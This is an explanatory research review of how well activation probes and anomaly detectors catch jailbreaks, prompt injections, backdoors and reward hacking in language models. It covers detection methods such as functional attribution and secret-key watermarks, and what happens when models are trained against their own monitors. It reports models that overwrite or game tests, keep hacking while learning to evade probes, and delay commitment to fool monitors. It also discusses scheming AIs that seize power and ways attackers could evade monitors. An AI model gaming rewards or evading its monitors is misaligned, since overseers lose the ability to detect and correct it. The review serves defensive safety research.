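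They also found signs that the training works by moving the activations in a consistent direction just before the model replies. In Qwen3-8B, adding this direction to the original model's activations made it refuse jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the trained model's activations made that model comply. The effect was only partial in three of the other four models. When Shah and colleagues replaced the trained models' reasoning with reasoning that favored compliance, all five still refused at least 98% of the time. The decision to refuse therefore seems to form before the reasoning starts, at the positions where the training acts. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, which extends the approach to other parts of the network, finds that activation-level methods, unlike output-level training, converge on a similar correction in the middle layers.

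### What this should do to a monitor

These experiments measured how often attacks succeed, not how often a monitor would catch them, so we can only infer the effect on monitoring. That effect depends on what the monitor looks for and on the clean version of the attacked prompt.

The clean version of a jailbreak is a plain harmful request. If the training works, the disguised request produces nearly the same activations as the plain one at the end of the prompt. A monitor that looks for signs of the disguise should then get worse at that position, while a monitor for harmful requests should get better because the disguise no longer changes the activations much. The monitor for harmful requests may not need refitting, since the training pulls activations toward those of the original model.

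The clean version of a prompt injection is usually a harmless task, so successful training makes the attacked prompt look harmless at the end. Monitors of both kinds should therefore detect fewer injections, but this matters little as long as the model ignores them.

If the model refuses a plain harmful request but complies with a disguised version, it must still process the two differently. The difference may lie in the activations that the training was meant to match. In that case the model has probably failed to represent the request as harmful, and a probe that relies on the same signal would miss it too. A monitor for harmful requests could therefore get better at detecting jailbreaks in general and still miss most of those that work. Alternatively, the difference may arise later, because the model can still refer back to the disguise while it writes its reply. A probe at the end of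 the prompt might then catch the attack even though the model complied.

Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model with activation-level consistency training and another with output-level consistency training, then fitting the same monitors to each. According to Shah and colleagues' summary of earlier work, activation-level training reduces the distance between clean and attacked activations, while output-level training increases it. If this distance makes attacks visible, monitors should detect them less well after activation-level training and better after output-level training.

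### How many attacks get through undetected

A defender who has to choose between a more robust model and a more easily monitored one should care about attacks that both succeed and go unnoticed. Their share of all attacks is

undetected successes = success rate × miss rate

where the miss rate counts only attacks that succeed.

| Model | Attacks that succeed | Successful attacks caught | Undetected successes |
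| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately robust | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Highly robust | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Even if robustness prevents the monitor from detecting any attacks, it still makes the model safer if it lowers the attack success rate enough. In this example, the rate would have to fall below 20%. If the monitor still detected half of the successful attacks on the moderately robust model, that model would be as safe as the ordinary one.

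The results of Shah and colleagues show how much depends on the type of attack. Suppose, pessimistically, that activation consistency training left every surviving attack invisible. Against jailbreaks on Gemma-4-E4B-it, it would still be better than leaving the model untrained, unless a monitor on the untrained model caught more than about 63% of successful cases. For the other four models the figure is 86% or higher. Against injections on Qwen3-8B, a monitor that caught more than 38% would be enough to make the untrained model the better choice. (Since a case counts as a success if any attempt works, catching it here means catching every attempt that works.)

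Shah and colleagues do a similar calculation for PromptArmor, a defense in which a language model checks incoming text for planted instructions. Using Qwen3-8B, PromptArmor flagged 21% of the attack prompts in one set of fixed injections. Without a defense, 63.6% of those attacks succeeded. Multiplying 63.6% by the 79% that were not flagged gives an estimated success rate of 50.2%. Activation consistency training reduced the success rate to 0.7%, and a monitor would have to catch about 99% of successful attacks to match that. The 50.2% estimate is right only if PromptArmor flags successful and failed attacks equally often, because the 21% is a share of all attack prompts, including those that failed.

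This assumption can be badly wrong if robustness hides attacks. Suppose that 10 of 100 attacks on the highly robust model succeed, and that a monitor flags the 90 that fail but none of the 10 that succeed. It flags more attacks than the 80 it caught on the ordinary model, even though it misses every successful one.

Alarms on failed attacks are still useful if the attacker can try again. If attempts are independent and the first alarm ends the attacker's access, the attacker's overall chance of success on the ordinary model is 20%, because the first attempt either succeeds unnoticed, with a probability of 20%, or triggers an alarm. On the highly robust model, each attempt has only a 10% chance of success, but if the monitor never raises an alarm, the attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success is 27% after three attempts and approaches 100% with more. If the monitor instead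 flags 90% of failed attempts but misses every successful one, the attacker's chance of succeeding before an alarm is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.81), or about 11%.

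## Whether normal-looking activations can carry harmful behavior

A monitor can miss more attacks if a model can behave harmfully while its activations look ordinary. One hypothesis is that each kind of harmful behavior depends on a few directions in activation space, so a monitor that reads those directions would catch the behavior however an attacker caused it. The opposing hypothesis is that many different activations can produce the same behavior, so a monitor trained on some of them would miss others.

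### A few directions or many

Most of the evidence concerns refusal. *Minionese* (2026) recounts an influential experiment in which removing a single direction from a model's activations stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. A later experiment found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, at an earlier position in the prompt. A model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal, so a probe for harmfulness could catch the jailbreak. However, *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions are close together, with a cosine similarity between 0.76 and 0.97 of the attainable maximum, depending on the model.

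*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the opposing hypothesis. It reports that infinitely many directions can each control refusal, and that they form a cone between a few basic directions. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) says it is still unclear how many directions are needed to control refusal, and that successfully adding a direction doesn't show that it gives reliable control on its own. Even reliable control isn't enough for a monitor, which needs a direction that the behavior requires on every input.

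*Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) shows mathematically that simple linear networks can have different hidden activations and compute identical outputs. The result compares networks with different weights, so it is more relevant to what training can do to a model than to what an attacker can do to one whose weights are fixed.

In a fixed network, both hypotheses can be true at once. Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and the network misbehaves whenever h₁ + h₂ exceeds 3. The activations (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4) all produce the behavior. A probe trained on attacks like the first might learn to flag h₁ > 3, which would miss the other two. A probe that measured the sum would catch all three. In practice, the difficulty is finding the sum, and a language model may have no such quantity at any one layer, because harmfulness is a property of a whole response and the network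 computes one token at a time.

Bailey and colleagues found that deliberate attacks could get past monitors that caught ordinary jailbreaks, though some probe designs were harder to evade. This favors the second hypothesis, at least for the monitors they tested. But evading the monitor made the model worse at a complex task, writing SQL database code, which suggests that the normal-looking activations were not a perfect substitute for the usual ones.

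### Unusual behavior that nobody hides

Monitors can also miss unusual behavior when no attacker is involved. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports EleutherAI's tests on models trained to answer questions correctly when the prompt named a character such as Alice, and to follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it named one such as Bob. The team fitted anomaly detectors to activations on easy Alice questions, then tested whether they could tell hard Bob questions from hard Alice ones.

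In an earlier version, every normal prompt contained the name "Alice", so a detector could succeed by detecting the name. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* gives an average AUROC of 0.95 for that version. Johnston and colleagues used 16 names of each kind and tested the detectors on unseen names, which made most of the tasks harder. On Mistral 7B, the Mahalanobis distance still had an average AUROC of 0.816, and a detector that also had access to the unlabeled test questions as a batch reached 0.936. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same two detectors scored 0.741 and 0.791.

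The averages hide a sharp division between kinds of question. The table gives the mean AUROC across detectors for six of the ten datasets.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama learn the quirk? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | Yes |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | Yes |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | Yes |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | Yes |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 | No |
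| Logical inference between sentences | 0.736 | 0.529 | No |

We can learn little about monitoring Llama from the last two rows, because there was no unusual behavior to detect. The most informative case is city populations, where Llama did learn to answer differently for Bob but the detectors did no better than guessing. That dataset is flawed, because the correct answer was "true" for all the easy normal questions and "false" for all the hard ones. But the detectors for Mistral did well despite the same flaw.

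EleutherAI found that Llama was less confident in its quirks than Mistral, which explains part of the difference. A better predictor was how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob were. The measure of separation at a given layer is

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the two averages and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of all the activations, added up over every dimension. According to Johnston and colleagues, no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

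The two kinds of activation can be distinguishable even when S is low. Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent dimensions, each with a variance of 1 within each group, and Bob's activations differ from Alice's by an average of 3 along one dimension. Then S is about 0.009. A Mahalanobis detector adds up deviations over all 1,000 dimensions, so noise from the other 999 mostly hides the difference, and its AUROC is about 0.56. A probe along the right dimension would have an AUROC of about 0.98. Llama's quirks could depend on a few directions, as the first hypothesis holds, and an anomaly detector could still miss them. None of EleutherAI's detectors had labeled examples of Bob's behavior to learn such a direction from.

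Changing the detector didn't help much. Across datasets and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores correlated at 0.97 with those of a detector based on nearby examples, and at 0.99 with those of one that counted unfamiliar sparse-autoencoder features. Detectors based on attribution were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, and clearly did better on Llama's sentiment questions. But they did worse overall, and combining them with activations brought no improvement. EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important unusual behavior that these methods can't reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority. Two models are too few to tell whether more capable models are harder to monitor in general.

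### Asking whether the output has its usual cause

The quirky models were a test case for a more ambitious proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which suggests checking whether a model produced an output for the usual reasons. Its example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. Throughout training, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. If a thief replaces it with a fake, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason.

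An ordinary anomaly detector looks for unusual inputs or activations, while mechanistic anomaly detection looks for an unusual connection between the input and the output. How unusual an input looks doesn't determine whether that connection is unusual, so the method, if it worked, could catch some attacks whose activations look normal. It might still miss an attack on a robust classifier that adds real cat features to a picture of a dog, because the network would then produce the label "cat" in its usual way.

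The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes first explaining how the model's internals produce the output on trusted data. The method then flags a new output as suspicious if some part of that explanation covers nearly all the trusted cases but not the new one. Suppose one honest cause accounts for 99.4% of trusted cases, another for 0.5%, and undetected tampering for 0.1%. If "nearly all" means 99%, the first cause is enough by itself, so the method flags both tampering and the rare honest cause. If it means 99.8%, the explanation has to include both honest causes, so the method flags only tampering.

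Honest causes that never occurred in the trusted data are a more serious problem. If no one tried to steal the diamond during training, a new defense against a thief might look as abnormal as tampering. ARC tentatively proposes using several sensors. When the diamond is safe, the camera and the pressure plate under it agree because of that one fact, whereas a thief has to fool each sensor separately.

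In the essay *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former ARC researcher doubts that mechanistic anomaly detection can separate tampering from harmless novelty, and notes that ARC had nothing close to a working algorithm. The essay also questions whether the method would catch a scheming AI, one that behaves well only until it can safely seize power. Such an AI's good behavior and its betrayal would serve the same goal, so it might be acting for its usual reason even when it betrays. In a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, another essay on ARC's work, someone who has since returned to ARC says that it had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who proposed the method and came back to lead ARC in 2026, still gives a less than one-half chance that good explanations of neural networks are practical to find.

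### Nudging the model's parameters

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a practical way to test whether two inputs rely on the same parts of a model, without explaining how the model processes either one. It involves changing the model's parameters slightly and observing which inputs are affected together. The method has five steps.

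1. The developer collects trusted inputs that the model is known to process normally.
2. The model answers each trusted input and each new one. From then on, the method treats the model's own answer as the correct one, so it needs no labels for new inputs.
3. A program makes hundreds or thousands of small random changes to the parameters, while keeping them close to their original values and keeping the loss on normal data low.
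4. After each change, the program records the loss on every input, which measures how far the altered model has moved away from its original answer.
5. The program calculates how closely the losses on the new input rise and fall with those on the trusted inputs. If the correlation is low, it flags the new input.

In symbols, the basic score for a new input x with original answer ŷ is

average over trusted z of Corr( L(z; θ), L(x, ŷ; θ) )

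where L is the loss and the correlation is taken over the altered parameters θ. A low score is suspicious.

Suppose an image classifier has one part that recognizes wings and a separate part that recognizes a hidden trigger, which makes the classifier answer "airplane". Let a and b be random changes of equal size to the wing part and the trigger part, respectively. The loss on a trusted picture of an airplane changes by 2a. The loss on a new, ordinary picture of an airplane changes by 3a + b, which has a correlation of 0.95 with the change on the trusted picture. The loss on a picture with the trigger changes by a + 5b, and the correlation is only 0.20. The classifier answers "airplane" in all three cases, but in the third its answer depends mainly on the part that recognizes the trigger.

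This example involves a backdoor, a behavior trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. Keenan and colleagues argue that backdoors should be easy to detect this way because whoever installs one wants the model to behave normally otherwise, so the backdoor has to rely on parameter changes that barely affect normal inputs. In a network of about 12,500 parameters, small enough to check this, 208 directions in parameter space accounted for 90% of the loss's sensitivity on clean inputs, compared with 1,605 directions on backdoored inputs.

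The main test on image classifiers covered seven kinds of backdoor and four datasets. The researchers rated each defense on how well it stopped attacks and how rarely it mishandled clean pictures. A defense that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. Functional attribution averaged 0.93, and the best competing defense averaged 0.83. These figures are somewhat optimistic for real use, because the researchers gave each input detector the threshold that maximized its rating. When only 0.1% of the training data contained the trigger, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59, respectively.

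The results on language models were stronger. The table gives the AUROC for separating inputs that trigger a backdoor from normal ones after each model's longest training run.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed phrase, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
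| User's occupation, inferred from a biography | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed phrase, model trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The third row is the best evidence that functional attribution adds something to activation monitoring. Nobody had trained that model to hide its backdoor, yet the Mahalanobis distance did barely better than chance.

The last row is less conclusive than it looks because the training targeted only the Mahalanobis detector. Another activation-based detector still had an AUROC of 0.910, although a third detector's fell to 0.365. Functional attribution's perfect score shows that a very different monitor can still detect a behavior that is hidden from the first. But Keenan and colleagues did not train a model to evade functional attribution, so the method has not yet had the kind of test that many earlier detectors failed.

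Keenan and colleagues also tested the method on an arithmetic version of the quirky models and separated Alice from Bob perfectly. But arithmetic was already easy for activation-based detectors, and this time the trusted and test questions were equally difficult. The city-population questions on Llama would be a better test.

A variant of functional attribution that examines all the test pictures together was also tested on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Its AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.98 against four standard adversarial attacks. None of the attacks was designed to evade the method, and the classifier had no adversarial training, so we don't know whether functional attribution would succeed on a robust classifier, where EleutherAI's Mahalanobis detector failed. The argument about backdoors doesn't apply to adversarial examples, because nobody installs them in a separate part of the network.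 If the attacks that still work on a robust classifier use the same features as real members of the wrong class, the losses on attacked and trusted pictures should rise and fall together.

The method is also slow. On a powerful graphics processor, it took about 26 seconds per input for Llama 3.1 8B and 12 seconds for Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast activation monitor with a low threshold to choose which inputs to examine. This works only if the fast monitor can partly recognize the attack. If its AUROC were 0.554, as in the third row, and its scores for normal and backdoored inputs followed bell curves of equal width, it would have to flag about 93% of normal inputs to catch 95% of the backdoored ones.

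The trusted examples also have to be clean. In one image test, a version of the method reached an AUROC of 0.988 with just 50 trusted examples. With a much larger trusted set, the same version reached 0.997, but this fell to 0.878 when 5% of the set contained the backdoor's trigger.

### A monitor with a secret key

*Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. An attacker with a copy of a monitor can prepare an attack against it in private, and the provider sees only the finished version. Even without an exact copy, an attacker can train a similar probe on the same public model, which will probably use much the same direction. The paper's solution is to choose the direction at random and keep it secret.

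The provider uses a secret key to generate a random direction w for each of several layers. It then fine-tunes the model on labeled responses, so that its activations h point toward w when a response breaks the provider's rules and away from w when it doesn't. A second term in the training keeps the model's outputs close to those of the original. When the model is in use, the monitor computes

h·w / (‖h‖ ‖w‖)

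for each token of the response, adds the values across layers, and averages them with more weight on later tokens. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. The calculation adds almost no cost. Since random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular, an attack that evades one key should have no special advantage against another.

Aremu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the original model and the monitoring method, has unlimited computing power, and can send the deployed model any number of prompts. The attacker doesn't know the key and never learns whether the monitor raised an alarm.

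The table shows the share of harmful responses from Qwen2.5-7B that each monitor missed at a false-positive rate of 1%. Both columns use the same family of jailbreaks. In the second column, the attacker prepared the jailbreaks against a substitute for the real monitor. For the watermark, the substitute had a different key.

| Monitor | Attacker ignores the monitor | Attacker prepares against a substitute |
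| --- | --- | --- |
| LlamaGuard (reads text) | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard (reads text) | 88% | 79% |
| Probe on activations | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% |

Preparation helped the attacker evade the probe, as expected, but made the attack easier for the watermark to catch. Aremu and colleagues emphasize the second column, where the watermark missed less than half as many harmful responses as the next-best monitor. But a sensible attacker would use whichever version works better. Against that attacker, the watermark improved on the other monitors but still missed 68% of harmful responses, compared with 88% for Qwen3Guard and 93% for the probe. Its AUROC against the same attack was 0.90, another case of a high AUROC with a low catch rate.

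The watermark missed between 34% and 67% of the jailbreaks in three other families, all designed without regard to the monitor. It did better than the other monitors on two of the families, but on the third it missed 46%, compared with 33% for the probe.

The secret key limited how well attacks carried over from one key to another. Depending on the pair of keys, 24% to 59% of the attacks that evaded one also evaded the other. Only 16 of 1,000 candidate attacks evaded four keys at once, and 6 of those 16 evaded a fifth. Sixteen attacks are too few to show whether preparing an attack against several keys helps it evade another.

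Aremu and colleagues think the attacks that carry over produce responses with a weak watermark under any key. We would expect this if the second hypothesis were true. The fine-tuning teaches the model to produce a certain direction alongside harmful responses, but nothing makes the direction necessary for producing them. A harmful response unlike the training examples may not have it.

The fine-tuning also lowered the model's score by 2.2 percentage points on a programming test and by 1.7 on school-level mathematics. But it lets a provider give each rule its own direction and find out which rule a response has broken. In a test with 20 made-up people whose secrets the model had memorized, the monitor identified 80% of the time whose secret a response had revealed, compared with 5% for guessing.

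Aremu and colleagues did not test attackers who can query the monitor. An attacker who obtained the fine-tuned model's weights might be able to find the secret direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless responses. An attacker without the weights could still learn which responses the monitor catches if the provider visibly acts on alarms, for example by suspending an account as soon as the monitor flags it. Someone with many accounts could use that information to prepare a better attack, so the secret protects the monitor best when the provider delays acting on alarms or hides the reason for its actions.

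## What happens when a model is trained against its own monitor

An outside attacker can only change a model's inputs, but training changes the model itself. A developer who rewards low monitor scores may therefore alter the activations that the monitor reads.

Developers still have a good reason to train a model against its own monitor. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for responses that score well, so the model often learns to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model learning to write code might overwrite the tests that check its answers. If a monitor can recognize reward hacking, developers can use its score as a penalty.

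### How a score can fall

A typical objective is to maximize, on average over the model's responses,

R(y) − α·m(h) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here R(y) is the reward for response y, m(h) is the monitor's score on the activations h, and α sets the size of the penalty. The last term limits how far the model's responses drift from the original model's. In that term, π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of y under the model in training and the original model. The average of their log ratio is the KL divergence, which measures this drift, and β sets its weight.

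Training can lower m(h) by teaching the model to stop hacking, but a model that keeps hacking can also get a low score. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. In semantic evasion, the model learns kinds of hack that the monitor already misjudged before training. In representation evasion, the same text comes to produce different activations. A developer can't tell from the score alone which of the three happened.

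An independent check of the responses shows whether the model still hacks. Wong and colleagues separate the two kinds of evasion by running the trained model's text through the original model. Suppose hacks scored 0.9 before training and 0.2 afterwards, and the later hacks score 0.5 on the original model's activations. Then the change in the text accounts for 0.4 of the fall, and the change in the activations, called representation drift, accounts for the other 0.3.

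The effect also depends on how the monitor's score enters training. If the developer only subtracts the score from the reward, the model learns which of its responses did better. If the developer adds the score to the loss and computes gradients through the monitor, the gradients also provide a direction in which to move each activation. For a linear probe, w·h + b, the gradient with respect to h is w, so training pushes the activations back along the direction the probe reads, whether or not the behavior changes too.

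### What decides between honesty and evasion

In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues trained a language model against a probe for deception, using programming problems that the model could appear to solve by hardcoding the answers to the visible tests. They varied the penalty for triggering the probe and the limit on how far the model could drift during training. Some settings produced honest models, and others produced obfuscation, where the model kept hardcoding answers but the probe no longer detected it.

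*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) summarizes the result as depending jointly on the strength of the detector, the size of the penalty and the limit on drift. With a weak limit, reward hacking and probe evasion were both common. Honesty appeared when the limit and the penalty were both strong enough. A plausible reason is that hacking and evasion both move the model away from its starting point, so a strong limit on drift favors giving up the hack. But the limit is based on KL divergence, which measures only the probabilities of responses, so it doesn't directly restrict changes to the activations that leave those probabilities the same.

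Wong and colleagues examined more closely what makes a detector strong enough. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems where it could overwrite the function that ran its tests, with ten runs for each setting. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, whether the penalty came from a probe or from a judge, a second language model that reads the responses. Against the probe, semantic evasion appeared first, and representation evasion followed once hacking was already common. Wong and colleagues point out that this contradicts the Atlas, since an ordinary penalty, applied only through the reward, was enough to change the activations.

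The monitors' accuracy before training poorly predicted how well they worked. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors with equal or higher accuracy, because its mistakes had no pattern for the model to learn.

The rewards show why patterns matter so much. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing the tests earned another 3. Suppose a flagged response loses 3 points. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and is falsely flagged 10% of the time, so it earns more, with an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points. But if the model finds a kind of hack that the monitor catches less than 75% of the time, that hack earns more than an honest attempt, however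 accurate the monitor is on other kinds.

When the monitor's penalty made up a larger share of the total reward, fewer runs ended in hacking (a correlation of −0.65), but representation drift affected the probes somewhat more. Small penalties didn't stop hacking at all. With the largest penalty, which was proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with models that gave only wrong answers while their activations moved away from the probe.

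Wong and colleagues avoided the drift by screening, which drops flagged responses from training instead of penalizing them. Screening kept the activations readable by the probe, but the model still learned hacks that the probe had misclassified from the start.

They also tried a probe fitted to hacks from three earlier runs without a monitor. When they repeated those three runs with the new probe, there was no hacking and no drift. In seven runs with the training data in a different order, the probe still suppressed hacking, but its scores drifted by an average of −0.32, compared with −0.24 for the ordinary probe. A developer who looked only at behavior in those seven runs would have missed the damage to the monitor.

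### Whether probes still work afterwards

If training makes a probe unreliable, a developer can fit a new one, as long as the information is still in the activations. Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested this in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* on Gemma-3-1B, a small model that had not had alignment training.

Wehner and Fritz's first method was preference training. The original model wrote five responses to each toxic comment, a probe picked the least and the most toxic, and training made the model favor the least toxic one. For comparison, they also used a text classifier in place of the probe. In the second method, they fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's score to the loss, with gradients flowing through the probe. They then measured the AUROC of probes held out of training and of new probes fitted to the trained model.

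| Training | Toxic responses | Held-out probes | New probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferences from text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no probe | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic comments, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

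The original model gave toxic responses 22% to 23% of the time. Preference training with probes lowered that rate. Training on toxic comments raised it, and adding a probe to the loss only slightly limited the increase.

Probes could still detect toxicity after every kind of probe-based training. Training with one probe in the loss lowered that probe's AUROC to 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty, but a new probe reached 0.973. Using ten probes did not change toxicity, but it made toxicity easier to detect after preference training, though not after the other method. The ten probes pointed in different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25, so there were many ways to read toxicity from the same layer.

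These figures come from one run per setting and 100 test prompts, so the gap between 11% and 15% is four responses. Low toxicity also leaves few toxic responses for fitting or testing a probe.

Wehner and Fritz were surprised that training on preferences from probes preserved detection better than training on preferences from a text classifier. They suggest that the model has to keep the distinction between toxic and harmless responses to learn the preference. A simpler explanation for why the probes kept working may be the order of the steps. The probe scored the original model's responses before training began, so training did not reward the model for changing its own activations.

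*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) describes the same protection in reinforcement learning. Its probe reads the activations of a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training can raise its reward only by changing what it writes. This rules out representation evasion but not semantic evasion. It also loses part of the advantage of reading activations, because the frozen copy's activations can't reveal anything that the trained model has computed but not written.

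*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used the riskier method of computing gradients through probes on the model being trained, with a KL limit on drift for harmless instructions. With fixed probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Harmfulness fell substantially when the researchers refitted the probes after every update. In a separate test of honesty under pressure, the reasoning model Qwen3-14B improved from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

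Refitting helps because a new probe can find the harmful direction after it has moved. The model can then avoid the penalty only by behaving better or by making harmful and harmless activations indistinguishable. The second outcome, which critics of refitting fear because it would leave no working probe, didn't happen here. New probes had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, about the same as before training.

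The new probes were tested on examples like those used to fit them, which for harmfulness were labeled responses from an existing dataset. A good result shows that the trained model's activations still distinguish harmful from harmless text when it processes responses it didn't write. It is weaker evidence that a probe would flag the harmful responses the trained model still writes itself.

The harmlessness training also made the models behave oddly. They explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. One model answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas, treating "bomb" as a word for a delicious dish, and many other responses were garbled. The penalty marks what a model should avoid but provides no example of a good answer. The honesty training did not have this problem.

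### When the monitor reads zero

Zhou and Tao tested how much a developer can conclude from a low score at the end of training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in a version of the Atlas's programming setup, with a weak limit on drift. One monitor was a probe. The other two estimated how early in its written reasoning the model settled on its final answer, because a hardcoded answer is available immediately. Before training, all three had an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.78.

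| Monitor used in training | Typical score by the end | Share of responses that hacked, in each run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | no score | 98% |
| Probe | about 0 | 95%, 97%, 96% |
| Early commitment, measured at five points | 0 | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| Early commitment, measured at one point | 0 | 93%, 13%, 9% |

The runs within each row differed only in their random seed, so a score of zero could mean that the model hacked about a tenth of the time or almost always. In the worst runs, the models had learned to delay committing to an answer and then hacked as before.

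The probe failed because Zhou and Tao had validated it at the end of the model's code but, during training, read it after an added question about truthfulness. At that position, its score was already close to zero at the first recorded step. The model didn't have to evade the probe, so these runs don't show whether a working probe would have controlled the hacking.

The two commitment monitors don't read activations, and three runs per monitor are too few to estimate how often each outcome occurs. But *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports the same problem with frozen activation probes, whose loss reached zero while the harmful behavior continued. Zhou and Tao conclude that developers need a check on behavior that isn't part of the training objective. In their experiment, this check was a set of tests that the model never saw.

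### The comparison with written reasoning

Google has seen something similar happen to written reasoning. Its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

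Over the same run, use of hacking-related terms fell by 61%, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, with unmentioned hacks rising from 11 to 46 and openly mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop.

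As with written reasoning, the signal of misbehavior in a model's activations can fall while the misbehavior gets worse. Detection may be easier to restore with activations. If a model takes a shortcut without writing about it, a better monitor can't recover words that aren't there, but the model still has to compute the shortcut, and a new probe may find traces of that computation. However, the failure is harder to notice in activations. A person can compare a model's written reasoning with what it did and notice an omission, but nobody can read a vector of activations and see that its meaning has changed.

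Damage to written reasoning may be partly reversible too. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) started with a model that had learned to conceal its hacks from a monitor of its reasoning, which caught 1.4% of them. They then trained the model to write reasoning that made its final output more predictable, without giving it any feedback from a monitor. Afterwards the same monitor caught 37.4% of hacks, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. When they applied this training to models with undamaged reasoning, activation probes also got better at predicting unsafe behavior, so training on what a model writes can change how well activation monitors work.

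### Whether to train on internal signals

One argument for training on activations is that rewards based on outputs are also imperfect measures of what developers want, since a model can learn to produce responses that merely look honest. Activations may show whether a model believes what it writes, which is hard to specify in any other way. They can also supply feedback where human checking would be slow. *Features as Rewards* (2026) proposes using probes to reward factually correct claims, so that people don't have to investigate each one.

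Wong and colleagues got mixed results from this kind of training outside programming. In a medical chat task, a flawed reward taught the model to agree with patients' mistaken diagnoses. Screening with a probe, combined with easier problems and a lower alarm threshold, reduced this agreement to the rate of a model trained without the flaw, with little loss of performance. The same approach barely reduced invented facts in short biographies. In that task, the probe had caught 68% of the bad examples in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

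Critics call training a model against its activation monitors "the most forbidden technique" because, they argue, developers need at least one monitor that training hasn't touched. Developers who train on outputs can examine the model's activations if they suspect it is concealing something, but those who train on activations and then find nothing suspicious there may have nowhere else to look.

Keeping a few monitors out of training is one compromise, but it works only if models that learn to evade one monitor don't also evade the others. Held-out probes still worked in the toxicity experiments, but held-out text judges did worse. When Wong and colleagues trained models against one judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three held-out judges fell by 30% to 34%. *Neural Chameleons* (2025) reports that models trained to evade some activation monitors could also evade others they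 hadn't been trained against. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, found that some models can partly control their own activations when asked. Neither result shows that ordinary training with a probe would teach a model to evade every monitor, but both make it harder to assume that a held-out monitor is safe from evasion.

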